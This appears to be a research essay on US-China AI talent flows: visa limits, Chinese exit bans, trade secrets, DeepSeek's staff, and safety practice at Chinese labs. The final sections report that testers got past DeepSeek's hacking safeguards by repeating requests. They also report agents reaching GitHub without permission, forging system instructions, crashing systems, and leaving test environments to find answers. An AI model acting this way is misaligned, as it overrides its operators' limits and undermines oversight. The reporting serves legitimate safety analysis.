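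The proclamation most obviously affects graduates of universities with close military ties, such as Beihang in Beijing. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that it would keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. That estimate was a forecast for all of science and engineering, so it is weak evidence of how many future AI researchers went elsewhere.

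A second policy affects students who have already arrived. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. KrASIA reported that by December the administration had nevertheless begun revoking the visas of students with ties to China's government. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the students who lost visas worked on AI.

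Students at the conference were making plans around rules they could not predict. A doctoral student in Texas thought that people with O-1 visas, for people of extraordinary ability, would be safe, but was not sure what Trump would do. A Princeton student who was considering a job at ByteDance had heard a rumour that staff at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory could not use the same cloud services as their American colleagues. The student reasoned that, if that was true, it made more sense to join a Chinese company straight away.

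Many technology companies use the H-1B visa to hire foreign graduates. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. Immigration officials later said that employers did not owe it for someone already in the country who was switching from a student visa, which is how most Chinese graduates of American universities would apply. The measure was to lapse after twelve months unless the president extended it.

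The $100,000 fee is a small cost for a company that pays its researchers millions, but it matters much more to a university or a non-profit that tests AI models. It would therefore do more to keep young safety researchers out of the smaller organisations where they often start than to keep experienced engineers out of OpenAI.

### Fewer students after 2016

The best data on how US-China tension affected researchers' careers cover the years before all of these measures. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, studied what changed after relations began to worsen in 2016. They collected CVs that researchers had posted on ORCID, a public website for academic careers, and found 129,223 people who had started doctorates in science, engineering or medicine between 2008 and 2019. They then used an algorithm to infer from names which of these people were ethnically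 Chinese.

They then used difference-in-differences, with all other students as the comparison group. In simplified form, their equation was:

Y = β<sub>1</sub>C + β<sub>2</sub>P + β<sub>3</sub>(C × P) + controls

Y is 1 if the student enrolled in the United States and 0 otherwise. C marks ethnically Chinese students, and P marks doctorates that began in 2016 or later. β<sub>3</sub> measures how much more the Chinese students' likelihood of enrolling in the United States changed than other students' did. The regression controls for the year, the scientific field and the country of the student's previous degree.

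β<sub>3</sub> came out at about −0.035, a fall of 3.5 percentage points. Since 24% of the whole sample had enrolled in the United States, this amounts to a 15% drop. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, which makes it more plausible that the tensions caused the difference. Among students from the top tenth of universities the fall was larger, at 5.7 points, and those are the students whom frontier laboratories would be most likely to hire later.

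Most of the missing students do not seem to have stayed in China. Enrolment in other English-speaking countries rose by 2.2 points, and the researchers found no increase in China. A student who chose London over Boston could still join a frontier laboratory, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The 15% figure measures a fall in American training, which is not quite the same as a fall in foreign experience.

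Flynn and colleagues also estimated that 5,760 fewer Chinese students started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have. They began with 34,510 Chinese doctoral students in 2015 and assumed five equal year groups. Applying a 15% fall to those groups over four years gives only about 4,100, so they presumably used a different base rate. Several thousand is a reasonable estimate from either figure.

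Those who did study in America also became a little less likely to stay. Among 50,890 graduates of American universities, the share of ethnically Chinese graduates whose first job was in the country fell by 3.6 points relative to others, or about 4% of the overall average of about 85%. Some took jobs in other English-speaking countries. The study does not report how many went to China, so the fall cannot be used to estimate how many returned there.

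To measure the use of research, the study compared how often more than two million papers by teams in China cited American and British work. After 2016, the American share of their references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5% of its usual level. For recent papers among the most cited 1% in their field, the fall was 3.2 percentage points. American teams continued to cite Chinese work about as often as before, relative to British teams.

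This is surprising, because a scientist in Beijing can download an American paper whether or not anyone there has visited America. One explanation is that scientists learn what is worth reading from colleagues, so fewer visits and fewer shared students made new American work less familiar. Authors may also have avoided citing American papers for political reasons. The researchers favour the first explanation because the fall was largest for new and important work, whereas political avoidance should have affected old and new papers alike. That is a fair argument, but politically cautious authors might also find it easier to drop a recent reference than a classic that everybody cites.

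Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American work published about as much as before, at least until 2019. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published 8–11% less than comparable colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The data do not show whether those who stopped left the country or, for example, moved from a university to a company that publishes little.

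Formal rules seem to explain only part of the change. The declines began around 2016, before most of the concrete measures. They affected people whom the rules did not target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and probable Chinese Americans, whom the researchers identified by a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese given name. The declines were also larger in Republican-leaning states. The China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, produced only 77 cases but frightened far more people than the department charged. If fear is the main cause, repealing a visa rule may not bring students back soon.

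None of this is specific to AI, and the data end in 2019. ORCID users also publish more than other researchers. The study supports the general claim that hostility reduces arrivals, but it does not estimate the effect of the 2020 proclamation or anything later.

### When telling a colleague counts as an export

If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". A company must therefore get a licence before letting a Chinese citizen work with technology it may not freely send to China. Permanent residents (green card holders) are exempt.

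The rule applies only to technology that the government controls. The control list covers methods for designing and making advanced chips much more clearly than methods for training or testing a language model. A Chinese engineer could need a licence to work on a chip design but not to adjust which requests a model refuses.

The rule also excludes published information and "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A university team that studies how models distinguish tests from real use, and intends to publish its results, would normally be free to include Chinese students. A company's unpublished record of the tests that failed would not be excluded, but exporting it would require a licence only if the technology were on the control list.

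The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026), which compares the two countries, points out that the American system regulates transfers of technology. The system does not restrict people's movement based on what they know. A researcher does not export anything merely by flying from San Francisco to Shenzhen, but could break the law by explaining a controlled method to a new employer there.

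### What a leaver may take

Trade-secret law applies to a much larger part of what laboratories know. American law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not protect an employee's general skill and experience. A misuse classifier's threshold is probably a trade secret, but knowing how to set one is mostly general skill.

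Information about what does not work can also be a trade secret, because it saves a competitor the work of finding out. Suppose a safety researcher spent six months on a monitoring method that turned out to be useless. At a new company, she may use the judgement she gained, but handing over the results could be unlawful. It's hard to see how she could separate the two if a colleague suggests the same method and asks what she thinks. If she says nothing, to be cautious, the new team may waste six months as well.

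Employers in California have few ways to delay a researcher's move to a Chinese laboratory. The state voids almost all non-compete clauses, and since 2024 its law has treated them as unenforceable wherever and whenever they were signed. Under federal trade-secret law, a court can stop someone from taking a job only if there is evidence that the person is likely to misuse secrets, not simply because of what the person knows. An engineer can therefore leave Google and start at Alibaba within days, and Google would have a case only if the engineer took or used trade secrets.

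Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took more than a thousand of the company's confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while building up a start-up in China, according to prosecutors. They said he copied text from the files into a note-taking program on his laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

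The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, so this was capability know-how. It was all written down, and investigators could trace the uploads. The case may well deter people from copying documents, but it is less likely to stop a former colleague from mentioning in conversation that a test result looks too good.

Laboratories can also limit what employees know before they leave. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into closed groups, so that staff could discuss a project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. Any one departure then does less damage, but capability researchers also learn less about safety from their colleagues. An engineer who trains a model but never sees the results of its dangerous-capability tests can't take that knowledge to another laboratory.

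Secrecy within a company could leave safety staff with either broad or limited knowledge to take elsewhere. A company may let a few of them see every project, because somebody has to judge the risks of the whole system, and those few would then have unusually valuable knowledge to carry. Or it may show testers only the model and not the training methods, so they would leave knowing how the model failed but not how its developers fixed it.

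In September 2025, Anthropic stopped providing its services, including Claude, to companies more than half owned by companies headquartered in China or other places it does not serve. This restriction often comes up in discussions of visa rules and exit controls, but it doesn't stop an Anthropic researcher from joining a Chinese-owned firm or limit which nationalities Anthropic may hire.

### Asking permission to leave China

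Beijing tightened its control of AI researchers' travel in steps. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States because it feared data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Some engineers also had to report their foreign travel plans but could still travel freely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*.

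Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that people doing important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, leading academics and executives of state companies, but had not previously applied them to private AI firms.

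The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and no published rule sets out who needs approval. Officials add people to the list for their strategic value, not their seniority or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*. If that is right, a junior engineer with a rare skill could be on the list while a vice-president is not. Nobody outside the government knows how many people are on it, how long approval takes or how often officials refuse.

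In September China extended the requirement to some researchers' families. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, and that several people had already received notice. A traveller whose family stays behind has a strong reason to come home, so this rule should make emigration harder even for someone who gets permission to attend a conference.

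The best-documented exit bans concern Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. Its founders developed the agent in China and then moved operations to Singapore, taking only core technical staff. Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy the company for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that the deal must be undone, and on 1 September Manus said it was operating independently again, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

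Before the April order, China had stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. The bans dated from March. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the same newspaper, reported that Beijing was planning to lift them in mid-August, after the sale had collapsed.

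The founders could not leave China for about five months, and the timing suggests that Beijing used the bans to help force the sale's reversal. Moving the company to Singapore had not protected them once they were in China. A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory is in a very different position from a founder selling a company to Meta, but might still hesitate to visit Beijing after reading about the case.

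### Exit bans for breaking export rules

Since 15 September 2026, China has also had a published rule that links exit bans to technology, State Council Order 841. Most of its 19 articles cover ordinary border matters such as visa fraud and travel agents, but Article 4 lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (translation from Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026).

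Article 4 limits bans for visa fraud, or for crimes abroad against national security, to between six months and three years. It sets no limit for bans connected with export controls. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. Under Article 6, however, they may withhold notice if it could affect national security, so an engineer could learn about a ban at the airport.

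The order does not require all AI researchers to get permission to leave China. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis by two lawyers at a Chinese firm, concludes that it adds no general requirement to get approval before leaving the country. The separate approval requirement at Alibaba and DeepSeek applies to people whom officials consider important, whether or not they have broken any rule. China's internet regulator also sought to reassure the public that the order targets illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

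The government had stopped the Manus founders from leaving without this order, so the order may have changed the legal basis for exit bans more than their use. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on trade controls, thinks Article 4 now gives such bans a clear legal basis. The article's effect on researchers will depend on what counts as an export violation, which is about to change.

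On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would cover the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). One threshold is two trillion parameters, and another is ranking among the world's top ten on measures that include performance, usage and safety. Doing well on safety could therefore help bring a Chinese company's model under export control.

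The draft also affects know-how. The Russian technology site CNews reported in late October that the draft distinguishes foreigners who only use a Chinese AI service from foreign companies that gain the models, data or expertise needed to run or copy the service themselves. The government may approve the list by the end of the year, but a temporary duty to register some transfers took effect immediately.

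If the draft becomes law, an Alibaba engineer who explains an unpublished training method to a friend at Google might break an export rule, provided the method counts as controlled technology. Article 4 would then allow a ministry to stop the engineer from leaving China. This is an inference from reading the two rules together, and no such case is known.

Published research and open-source technology would stay outside the Chinese controls, much as published research stays outside the American ones. A safety team in either country can publish its methods online and discuss them freely. The legal risk comes from sharing unpublished knowledge, which is also the kind that depends most on people to carry it. A cautious researcher might respond by publishing more or by saying less in private.

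### More returns, fewer visits

The American rules reduce arrivals and the Chinese rules reduce departures, but neither country directly stops a Chinese researcher from going home. China wants its researchers back, and the United States does not require an OpenAI engineer to get permission before flying to Shanghai. The United States can prosecute someone like Ding, and it restricts what American citizens and green-card holders may do for advanced chipmakers in China, but no comparable rule covers ordinary work on language models.

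Returning to China has nevertheless become harder to reverse. When Yao left OpenAI for Tencent in 2025, he could suppose that he might work in California again. Someone making the same choice in late 2026 has to consider that Chinese officials may later stop them from leaving, and that an American consulate may refuse them a visa. Tom's Hardware suggested that the controls could discourage Chinese researchers abroad from going back at all. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Damien Ma of Carnegie China made a similar point, telling a Chinese-language newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

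Exit controls may deter researchers from returning to China less than they seem to. Someone who plans to settle there for good, with a senior post and ageing parents nearby, may not care much about travelling abroad. American hostility and Chinese salaries also encourage researchers to move, so returns could keep rising even if the controls deter some people. Nobody has measured the net effect on returns, because the controls on private firms are less than a year old.

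Visits are more exposed to travel restrictions than moves are. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 researchers return each year and each then makes two trips a year to see former colleagues, so each year's group makes 60 visits a year. If the number of returnees doubled but only one in five could travel, visits would fall to 24.

The people who can no longer travel are also likely to be the most useful contacts. If officials choose people for their strategic value, they are much more likely to list a returnee who runs post-training at a leading company than one who teaches at a provincial university. The post-training head knows which problems are current and whom to ask about them.

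In the sapphire case, the measurement worked only on the Moscow physicist's second trip to Glasgow. If he had needed approval for each trip, and an official had refused the second because one seemed enough, the Glasgow team might have concluded that the Russian results were wrong. When a method that worked in California fails on a Chinese model, a returnee from OpenAI may likewise need to talk in person with someone who has seen that failure before.

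Chinese researchers in America also have reasons not to travel. A student with an expired visa stamp who flies home for a holiday needs a new one to return, and visa revocations make that trip riskier. An experienced researcher may worry about Chinese exit bans as well. Visits to China could therefore fall, as could visits from China.

Exit controls should most directly reduce moves from Chinese companies to American ones, since an engineer on the list cannot simply accept an offer from Meta and leave. The Business Times suggested that engineers with global ambitions may choose to go abroad earlier in their careers. Those who do will leave before learning much about how Alibaba or DeepSeek tests a model, so American laboratories would gain talent but little Chinese safety know-how.

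Some contact between researchers will continue, since they can make video calls and foreigners can visit China. But a Chinese employee discussing unpublished work on a call with a former American colleague may worry about both employers and both governments. At least one chief scientist could still travel to Hong Kong in November 2026, when Yao spoke at a conference there. Chinese law treats a trip from the mainland to Hong Kong as leaving the country for border purposes, but it is unknown whether Yao needed permission.

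Conference attendance would be a simple measure of the change. NeurIPS lists who wrote every accepted paper, and its organisers know who attends. If authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek had as many papers accepted in 2026 as in 2025 but far fewer came in person, while attendance from Chinese universities held steady, the approval requirement would be the likely cause. If university attendance fell just as much, American visas would be a better explanation.

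## DeepSeek's domestically trained staff

Visas, secrecy and exit controls would matter less if a Chinese company could manage without people who had worked abroad, and DeepSeek is the usual example of one that did. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* quotes an interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said of the team behind its V2 model that "they are all local". If researchers trained in China could build models nearly as good as OpenAI's, perhaps they could also work out for themselves how to make those models safe.

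### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston have studied DeepSeek's staff twice, for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025), they looked up the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that takes authors' affiliations from the institutions they list on their papers. Of the 201 people with known affiliations, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions and 49 had been at an American one. Of those 49, 31 spent one year in the United States and only nine spent five years or more.

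In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published a follow-up, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| With known affiliations | 201 (90%) | 271 (76%) |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55% of those known) | 145 (53.5% of those known) |
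| Any American affiliation | 49 (24% of those known) | 80 (30% of those known) |
| The same, as a share of everyone credited | 22.0% | 22.5% |
| Average citations of those with an American affiliation | About 2,200 | 4,108 |
| Core authors only ever at Chinese institutions | 14 of 28 with data | 10 of 31 |

Among authors with known affiliations, the share with American experience rose from 24% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. But OpenAlex listed affiliations for nine in ten authors in 2025 and only three in four in 2026, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The authors without listed affiliations are probably junior. In the 2025 study, the ten who had a profile but no affiliation had published an average of about four papers each, so few of them are likely to have worked in America. If none of the authors without affiliations had worked there, the share of all credited authors with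 American experience barely changed. The update also used a stricter rule for which authors to include, which further weakens the comparison.

According to the South China Morning Post, the V3 paper credits 150 researchers and engineers, a data team of 31, and 18 business and compliance staff. The last two groups add little to a study of research talent, but annotators and compliance staff may do much of the work of deciding what a model should refuse.

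### Why so many of them "returned"

According to the update, 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and the length of an author's stay in America did not predict whether they went back. Zegart and Johnston had already argued in a Stanford brief, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), that America trains researchers who then go home and help China.

But everyone in the sample wrote papers for a Chinese company. A researcher who took a doctorate at Stanford and then settled in California would almost never appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in America and found 87 of 100 still there six years later. We should expect a high return rate among DeepSeek's authors even if very few Chinese researchers in America go home.

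The result on length of stay has the same problem, and it depends on only 13 people who had spent five years or more in the United States. Even if long stays made people somewhat less likely to return, a group this small could easily fail to show it.

More strangely, nearly a third of the mobile authors seemed to be outside China. In the 2025 study, 15 of DeepSeek's authors had a current American affiliation. Some may have been interns who left for an American doctorate, but that explanation is less plausible for the authors whom OpenAlex placed at Boston Children's Hospital, the drug company Otsuka and the health-care company Health First.

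### Researchers who share a name

OpenAlex uses an algorithm to assign papers to authors, and it can merge people with the same name. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) gives the example of one "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications. Chinese names are especially difficult because different characters are often spelled the same in the Latin alphabet. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) presents a better matching method, which made no false matches when it had the Chinese characters, but about 5% of its matches were wrong with romanised names.

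The effect on DeepSeek's core team may be large. Zegart and Johnston define this team as the 31 people credited on all five papers, and they found American affiliations for eight. Their paper mentions all eight by name at one point or another, so it is possible to compare them with other sources:

- Liang Wenfeng appears as someone who moved repeatedly between China and the United States. Exovera (2025), in a profile of DeepSeek, lists two degrees, both from Zhejiang University.
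- Zhenda Xie appears with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an optics society. Asia Times has him at Tsinghua from 2018 to 2023, taking a doctorate. The American record probably belongs to an optics researcher with the same name.
- Peiyi Wang appears as having moved to America and stayed, with an affiliation at Boston College. College Towns found a doctorate from Peking University, and KrASIA reported that Wang worked on one of DeepSeek's mathematics papers as a doctoral intern.

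College Towns found only Chinese universities for three more of the eight, Daya Guo, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao. OpenAlex places Zhu at Carnegie Mellon, which may be correct, since a visiting year abroad leaves no degree. Still, the number of core authors with American experience could be well below eight.

The update reports that ten of the 31 core authors have only been at Chinese institutions, which leaves 21 who might have been abroad. In 2025, the core team also had 31 members, of whom 14 had only been at Chinese institutions, 14 had been elsewhere, and three had no data. These should be the same 31 people, since anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, unless the stricter rule changed who counted. The drop from 14 to ten is more likely to come from changes in OpenAlex's records than from at least four people gaining a foreign affiliation in about a year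 while also being credited on DeepSeek's new papers. The 21 may also include people with no affiliation data, so it should be read as an upper limit on how many of the core team OpenAlex lists with a foreign affiliation.

Merged profiles could also explain why the authors with American affiliations have the most citations. If OpenAlex attributes an American professor's papers to a DeepSeek engineer, the engineer also gets the professor's university and citations. The American group would then look distinguished even if some of its members had never left China.

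OpenAlex was more reliable in another study. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that a hand check of 100 authors found 96% correctly matched. However, those authors had published at leading AI conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer of the names were Chinese.

The catalogue can also miss experience, because it may split one person's work between two profiles and doesn't record jobs that produced no papers. NBC Philadelphia carried a CNBC report that a number of DeepSeek's staff had American degrees and experience at Nvidia or Microsoft, according to their LinkedIn profiles. Neither company is among the 65 American institutions in the 2025 study.

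Checking people by hand avoids some of these errors. College Towns, a blog about universities, tried to find out where the 18 core contributors to R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous, had studied. It found details for 12, all of whom had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong. It also found two contributors to other DeepSeek papers with foreign doctorates, one from the University of Texas and one from Monash University in Australia. The Monash graduate had also been an intern at Nvidia. Liang's remark was therefore close to the truth for the people who mattered most to R1, though not for the whole company.

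For safety know-how, the kind of American experience matters more than the amount. Two of DeepSeek's authors were affiliated with Auburn University in Alabama, where they would not have learned how a company tests a frontier model before release. Google is the only one of the 65 American institutions that runs a frontier laboratory, and only one author had been affiliated with it. DeepSeek's hiring would tend to keep that number low. A headhunter quoted by KrASIA said that the company usually wanted people with no more than three to five years' experience and often rejected anyone with more than eight. That would exclude a Google veteran like ByteDance's Wu Yonghui.

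### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

A researcher can work for an American company without leaving China. Several of the people behind DeepSeek's R1 trained at Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

Zegart and Johnston do not explain how they classify Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. Microsoft isn't on their list of American institutions, so working there cannot have counted as American experience. They list Daya Guo under Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom, although Tech Buzz China reports that a Microsoft researcher in Asia co-supervised his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University. OpenAlex may have attached his Beijing work to Microsoft's British laboratory. Others who worked at the Beijing laboratory probably count as never having left Chinese institutions. If so, the 111 authors classified as having purely Chinese careers include some who learned research at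 an American company.

Asia Times linked five of R1's contributors to the laboratory. Guo, Xie and Yu Wu worked or trained there, while Zhibin Gou and Shao wrote papers with one of its researchers. The laboratory could also pass on American training indirectly. Baining Guo, the Microsoft scientist who advised Xie, earned his doctorate at Cornell.

The most important case here is Yu Wu, who runs DeepSeek's alignment team, according to *Y. Wu*, an entry in an online directory of language-model researchers. He was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia from 2013 to 2019 and then on its staff until 2023. He therefore spent ten years at an American company, but a count of people who had been abroad would not include him.

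Yu Wu's time at Microsoft doesn't mean he brought safety know-how to DeepSeek. His OpenReview profile lists speech as his speciality between 2020 and 2023. He left Microsoft in the year after ChatGPT came out, so he had little time there to learn how a company tests a popular chatbot. The directory lists his work at DeepSeek as covering writing, question answering, search and reasoning as well as safety, so safety may be a small part of the team's job.

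A newcomer to the Beijing laboratory today could learn more about safety. According to Microsoft, Fangzhao Wu, a researcher there, works mainly on responsible AI, especially the safety of language models, and Wu's group takes interns. An intern in the group might learn how to design a good attack on a model, but would be less likely to see managers argue over whether to delay a release.

Fewer students can now use this route. Asia Times reported that in early 2023 the laboratory stopped taking interns from certain universities because of their links with the Chinese military. Those universities probably included Beihang, where Wu studied, so a student like him might not be accepted today.

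DeepSeek needed foreign knowledge, including published research and the training some of its staff received from Microsoft. But it seems to have needed hardly anyone who had worked at a frontier laboratory in the United States.

### From capability to safety

The argument that DeepSeek could also develop good safety practice without hiring from abroad has three premises:

1. DeepSeek's models are close to the best in the world.
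2. People without experience of foreign frontier laboratories built them.
3. People who can teach themselves to make a model capable can also teach themselves to make it safe.

Good evidence supports the first premise if "close" is not read too strictly. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. V4, released in April 2026, was behind its American competitors on benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

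The evidence for the second claim is fairly good, despite the errors in OpenAlex. Merged profiles mostly make the staff look more international than they are, and the hand check of R1's core contributors also supports the claim.

There is almost no direct evidence for the third premise, and there is good reason to doubt it. A team trying to make a model more capable usually finds out quickly whether a method works. When DeepSeek built V2, it could measure that training cost 42.5% less than for its previous large model. When it trained an early version of R1 almost entirely by reinforcement learning, the model mixed languages and was hard to read. These problems were obvious, and DeepSeek's engineers changed the training to address them.

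Many safety failures are harder to see. Suppose a new method raises a model's score on a 500-question mathematics test from 50% to 60%. Those 50 extra correct answers are very unlikely to be luck. Now suppose a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 10,000, and a new safety method halves that rate. If the team tests each version on 10,000 conversations, the old version has a 37% chance of showing no failures and the new one has a 61% chance, so the team can learn very little from a clean result about whether the method worked.

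Testers can improve these odds by attacking the model, but they have to know where to attack. A fix can also do damage that nobody notices. If a team stopped language mixing by letting a grader score the model's reasoning, it would repeat OpenAI's and Anthropic's mistake, but the fix would seem to have worked because the reasoning would look tidier.

Defenders of the third premise can reply that DeepSeek doesn't have to find every failure itself. It can build tests from OpenAI's public accounts of prompt injection and the Hugging Face attack. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, outside researchers can also attack its models and report some failures that the company's own testing would miss. Neither method requires anyone to change jobs or get permission to travel.

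The reply is convincing for failures that somebody has already found and described, but weaker for those that developers keep private or describe too vaguely for others to test. Passing a published test is also weak evidence if the team has trained the model on similar examples. Outsiders' reports about an open-weight model mostly arrive after release, too late to fix copies already downloaded.

American laboratories had to learn much of this without anyone to copy, which also supports the third premise. OpenAI found and studied its accidental grading by itself, and nothing suggests that researchers in Hangzhou are less able to do such work. But OpenAI also learned from failures, including the attack on Hugging Face. A company without experienced people may have to repeat some of these failures before it knows what to test for.

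## Whether returnees have changed safety practice at Chinese firms

If experienced people can help a company avoid some of those failures, the Chinese developers that hired them should by now handle safety differently from those that didn't. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot each have someone senior who worked or studied in the United States. DeepSeek relies mostly on people who trained in China. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, probably belongs with DeepSeek, though nobody seems to have counted its staff in the same way.

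| Developer | Senior arrival from the US | Published safety framework | Tests for dangerous behaviour or abilities | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Wu Yonghui, February 2025 | None found | None found | AI data and safety department, reported August 2026 |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, summer 2025 | A general one, covering data, algorithms and operations | Hacking and biology, for Hy4, November 2026 | Internal security specialists |
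| Alibaba | Zhou Hao, January 2026 | None | Attempts to leave a test environment, September 2026 | The Qwen team and a company security team |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, its founder, back in China since 2019 | None found | Hacking, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | None found |
| DeepSeek | None known | None | Red-teaming, by its own account | Alignment team under Yu Wu |
| Zhipu | None known | None | Hacking, for GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None found |

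"None found" may only mean that a company keeps its work private. Even so, the developers with returnees don't stand out. Three of the six reported testing a new model's hacking ability before releasing its weights, and Zhipu was the first of them.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven specialists reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and graded each company in six areas. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0, and a company's overall score is its average across the six areas. The institute chose companies partly by their April ranking on a public leaderboard, and the index does not cover ByteDance, Tencent or Moonshot.

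| Area | Alibaba | Zhipu | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F |
| Current harms | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D− | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D− |
| Overall, July 2026 | 0.87 (D−) | 0.88 (D−) | 0.47 (F) |
| Overall, December 2025 | D− | D | D |

Alibaba is therefore the only company in this comparison with a known senior returnee, and it scored the same as Zhipu. Both were about 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek. Over six areas, that adds up to 2.4 points, roughly what a company would gain by raising one area from an F to a C+. The gap is big enough to take seriously, but returnees can't be the whole explanation, because Zhipu has the same lead with no known returnees.

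Openness may explain part of Zhipu's lead. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and answering is one of the indicators. The institute concedes it has trouble telling poor safety practice from poor disclosure.

None of the three companies has published a safety framework, and the reviewers thought each company's rating owed more to Chinese regulation than to its own leadership. They praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about how prone its models are to act against their developers' intentions, and Zhipu for its preparations to handle incidents.

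### DeepSeek's record and other outside tests

DeepSeek's safeguards look weak when outsiders test them. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards against hacking by simply repeating the request. If a model has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful request on each independent attempt, a tester who makes each request once will measure a failure rate of about 10%, but someone who makes the same request ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). An experienced tester would probably have repeated the question before release, and now that the finding is public, a beginner can do so too.

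In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This must partly reflect the model's popularity. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that DeepSeek also stayed out of the second round of safety commitments that Chinese developers made in 2025. DeepSeek says it carries out red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. It also advises users to restrict what agents may do and to have a person approve significant actions.

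Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, compared what Chinese developers' technical papers admit about misbehaving agents, and judged DeepSeek the most forthcoming and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, the least. DeepSeek reported that a model without permission to use GitHub, a code-sharing site, had reached it through another channel. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training, but left out the model's tendency to leave its test environment in search of answers.

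DeepSeek, which has hardly anyone from an American frontier laboratory, has told outsiders the most about this kind of failure. One likely reason is that it publishes its training methods in detail anyway, and an agent that crashes the training system is as much an engineering problem as a safety one.

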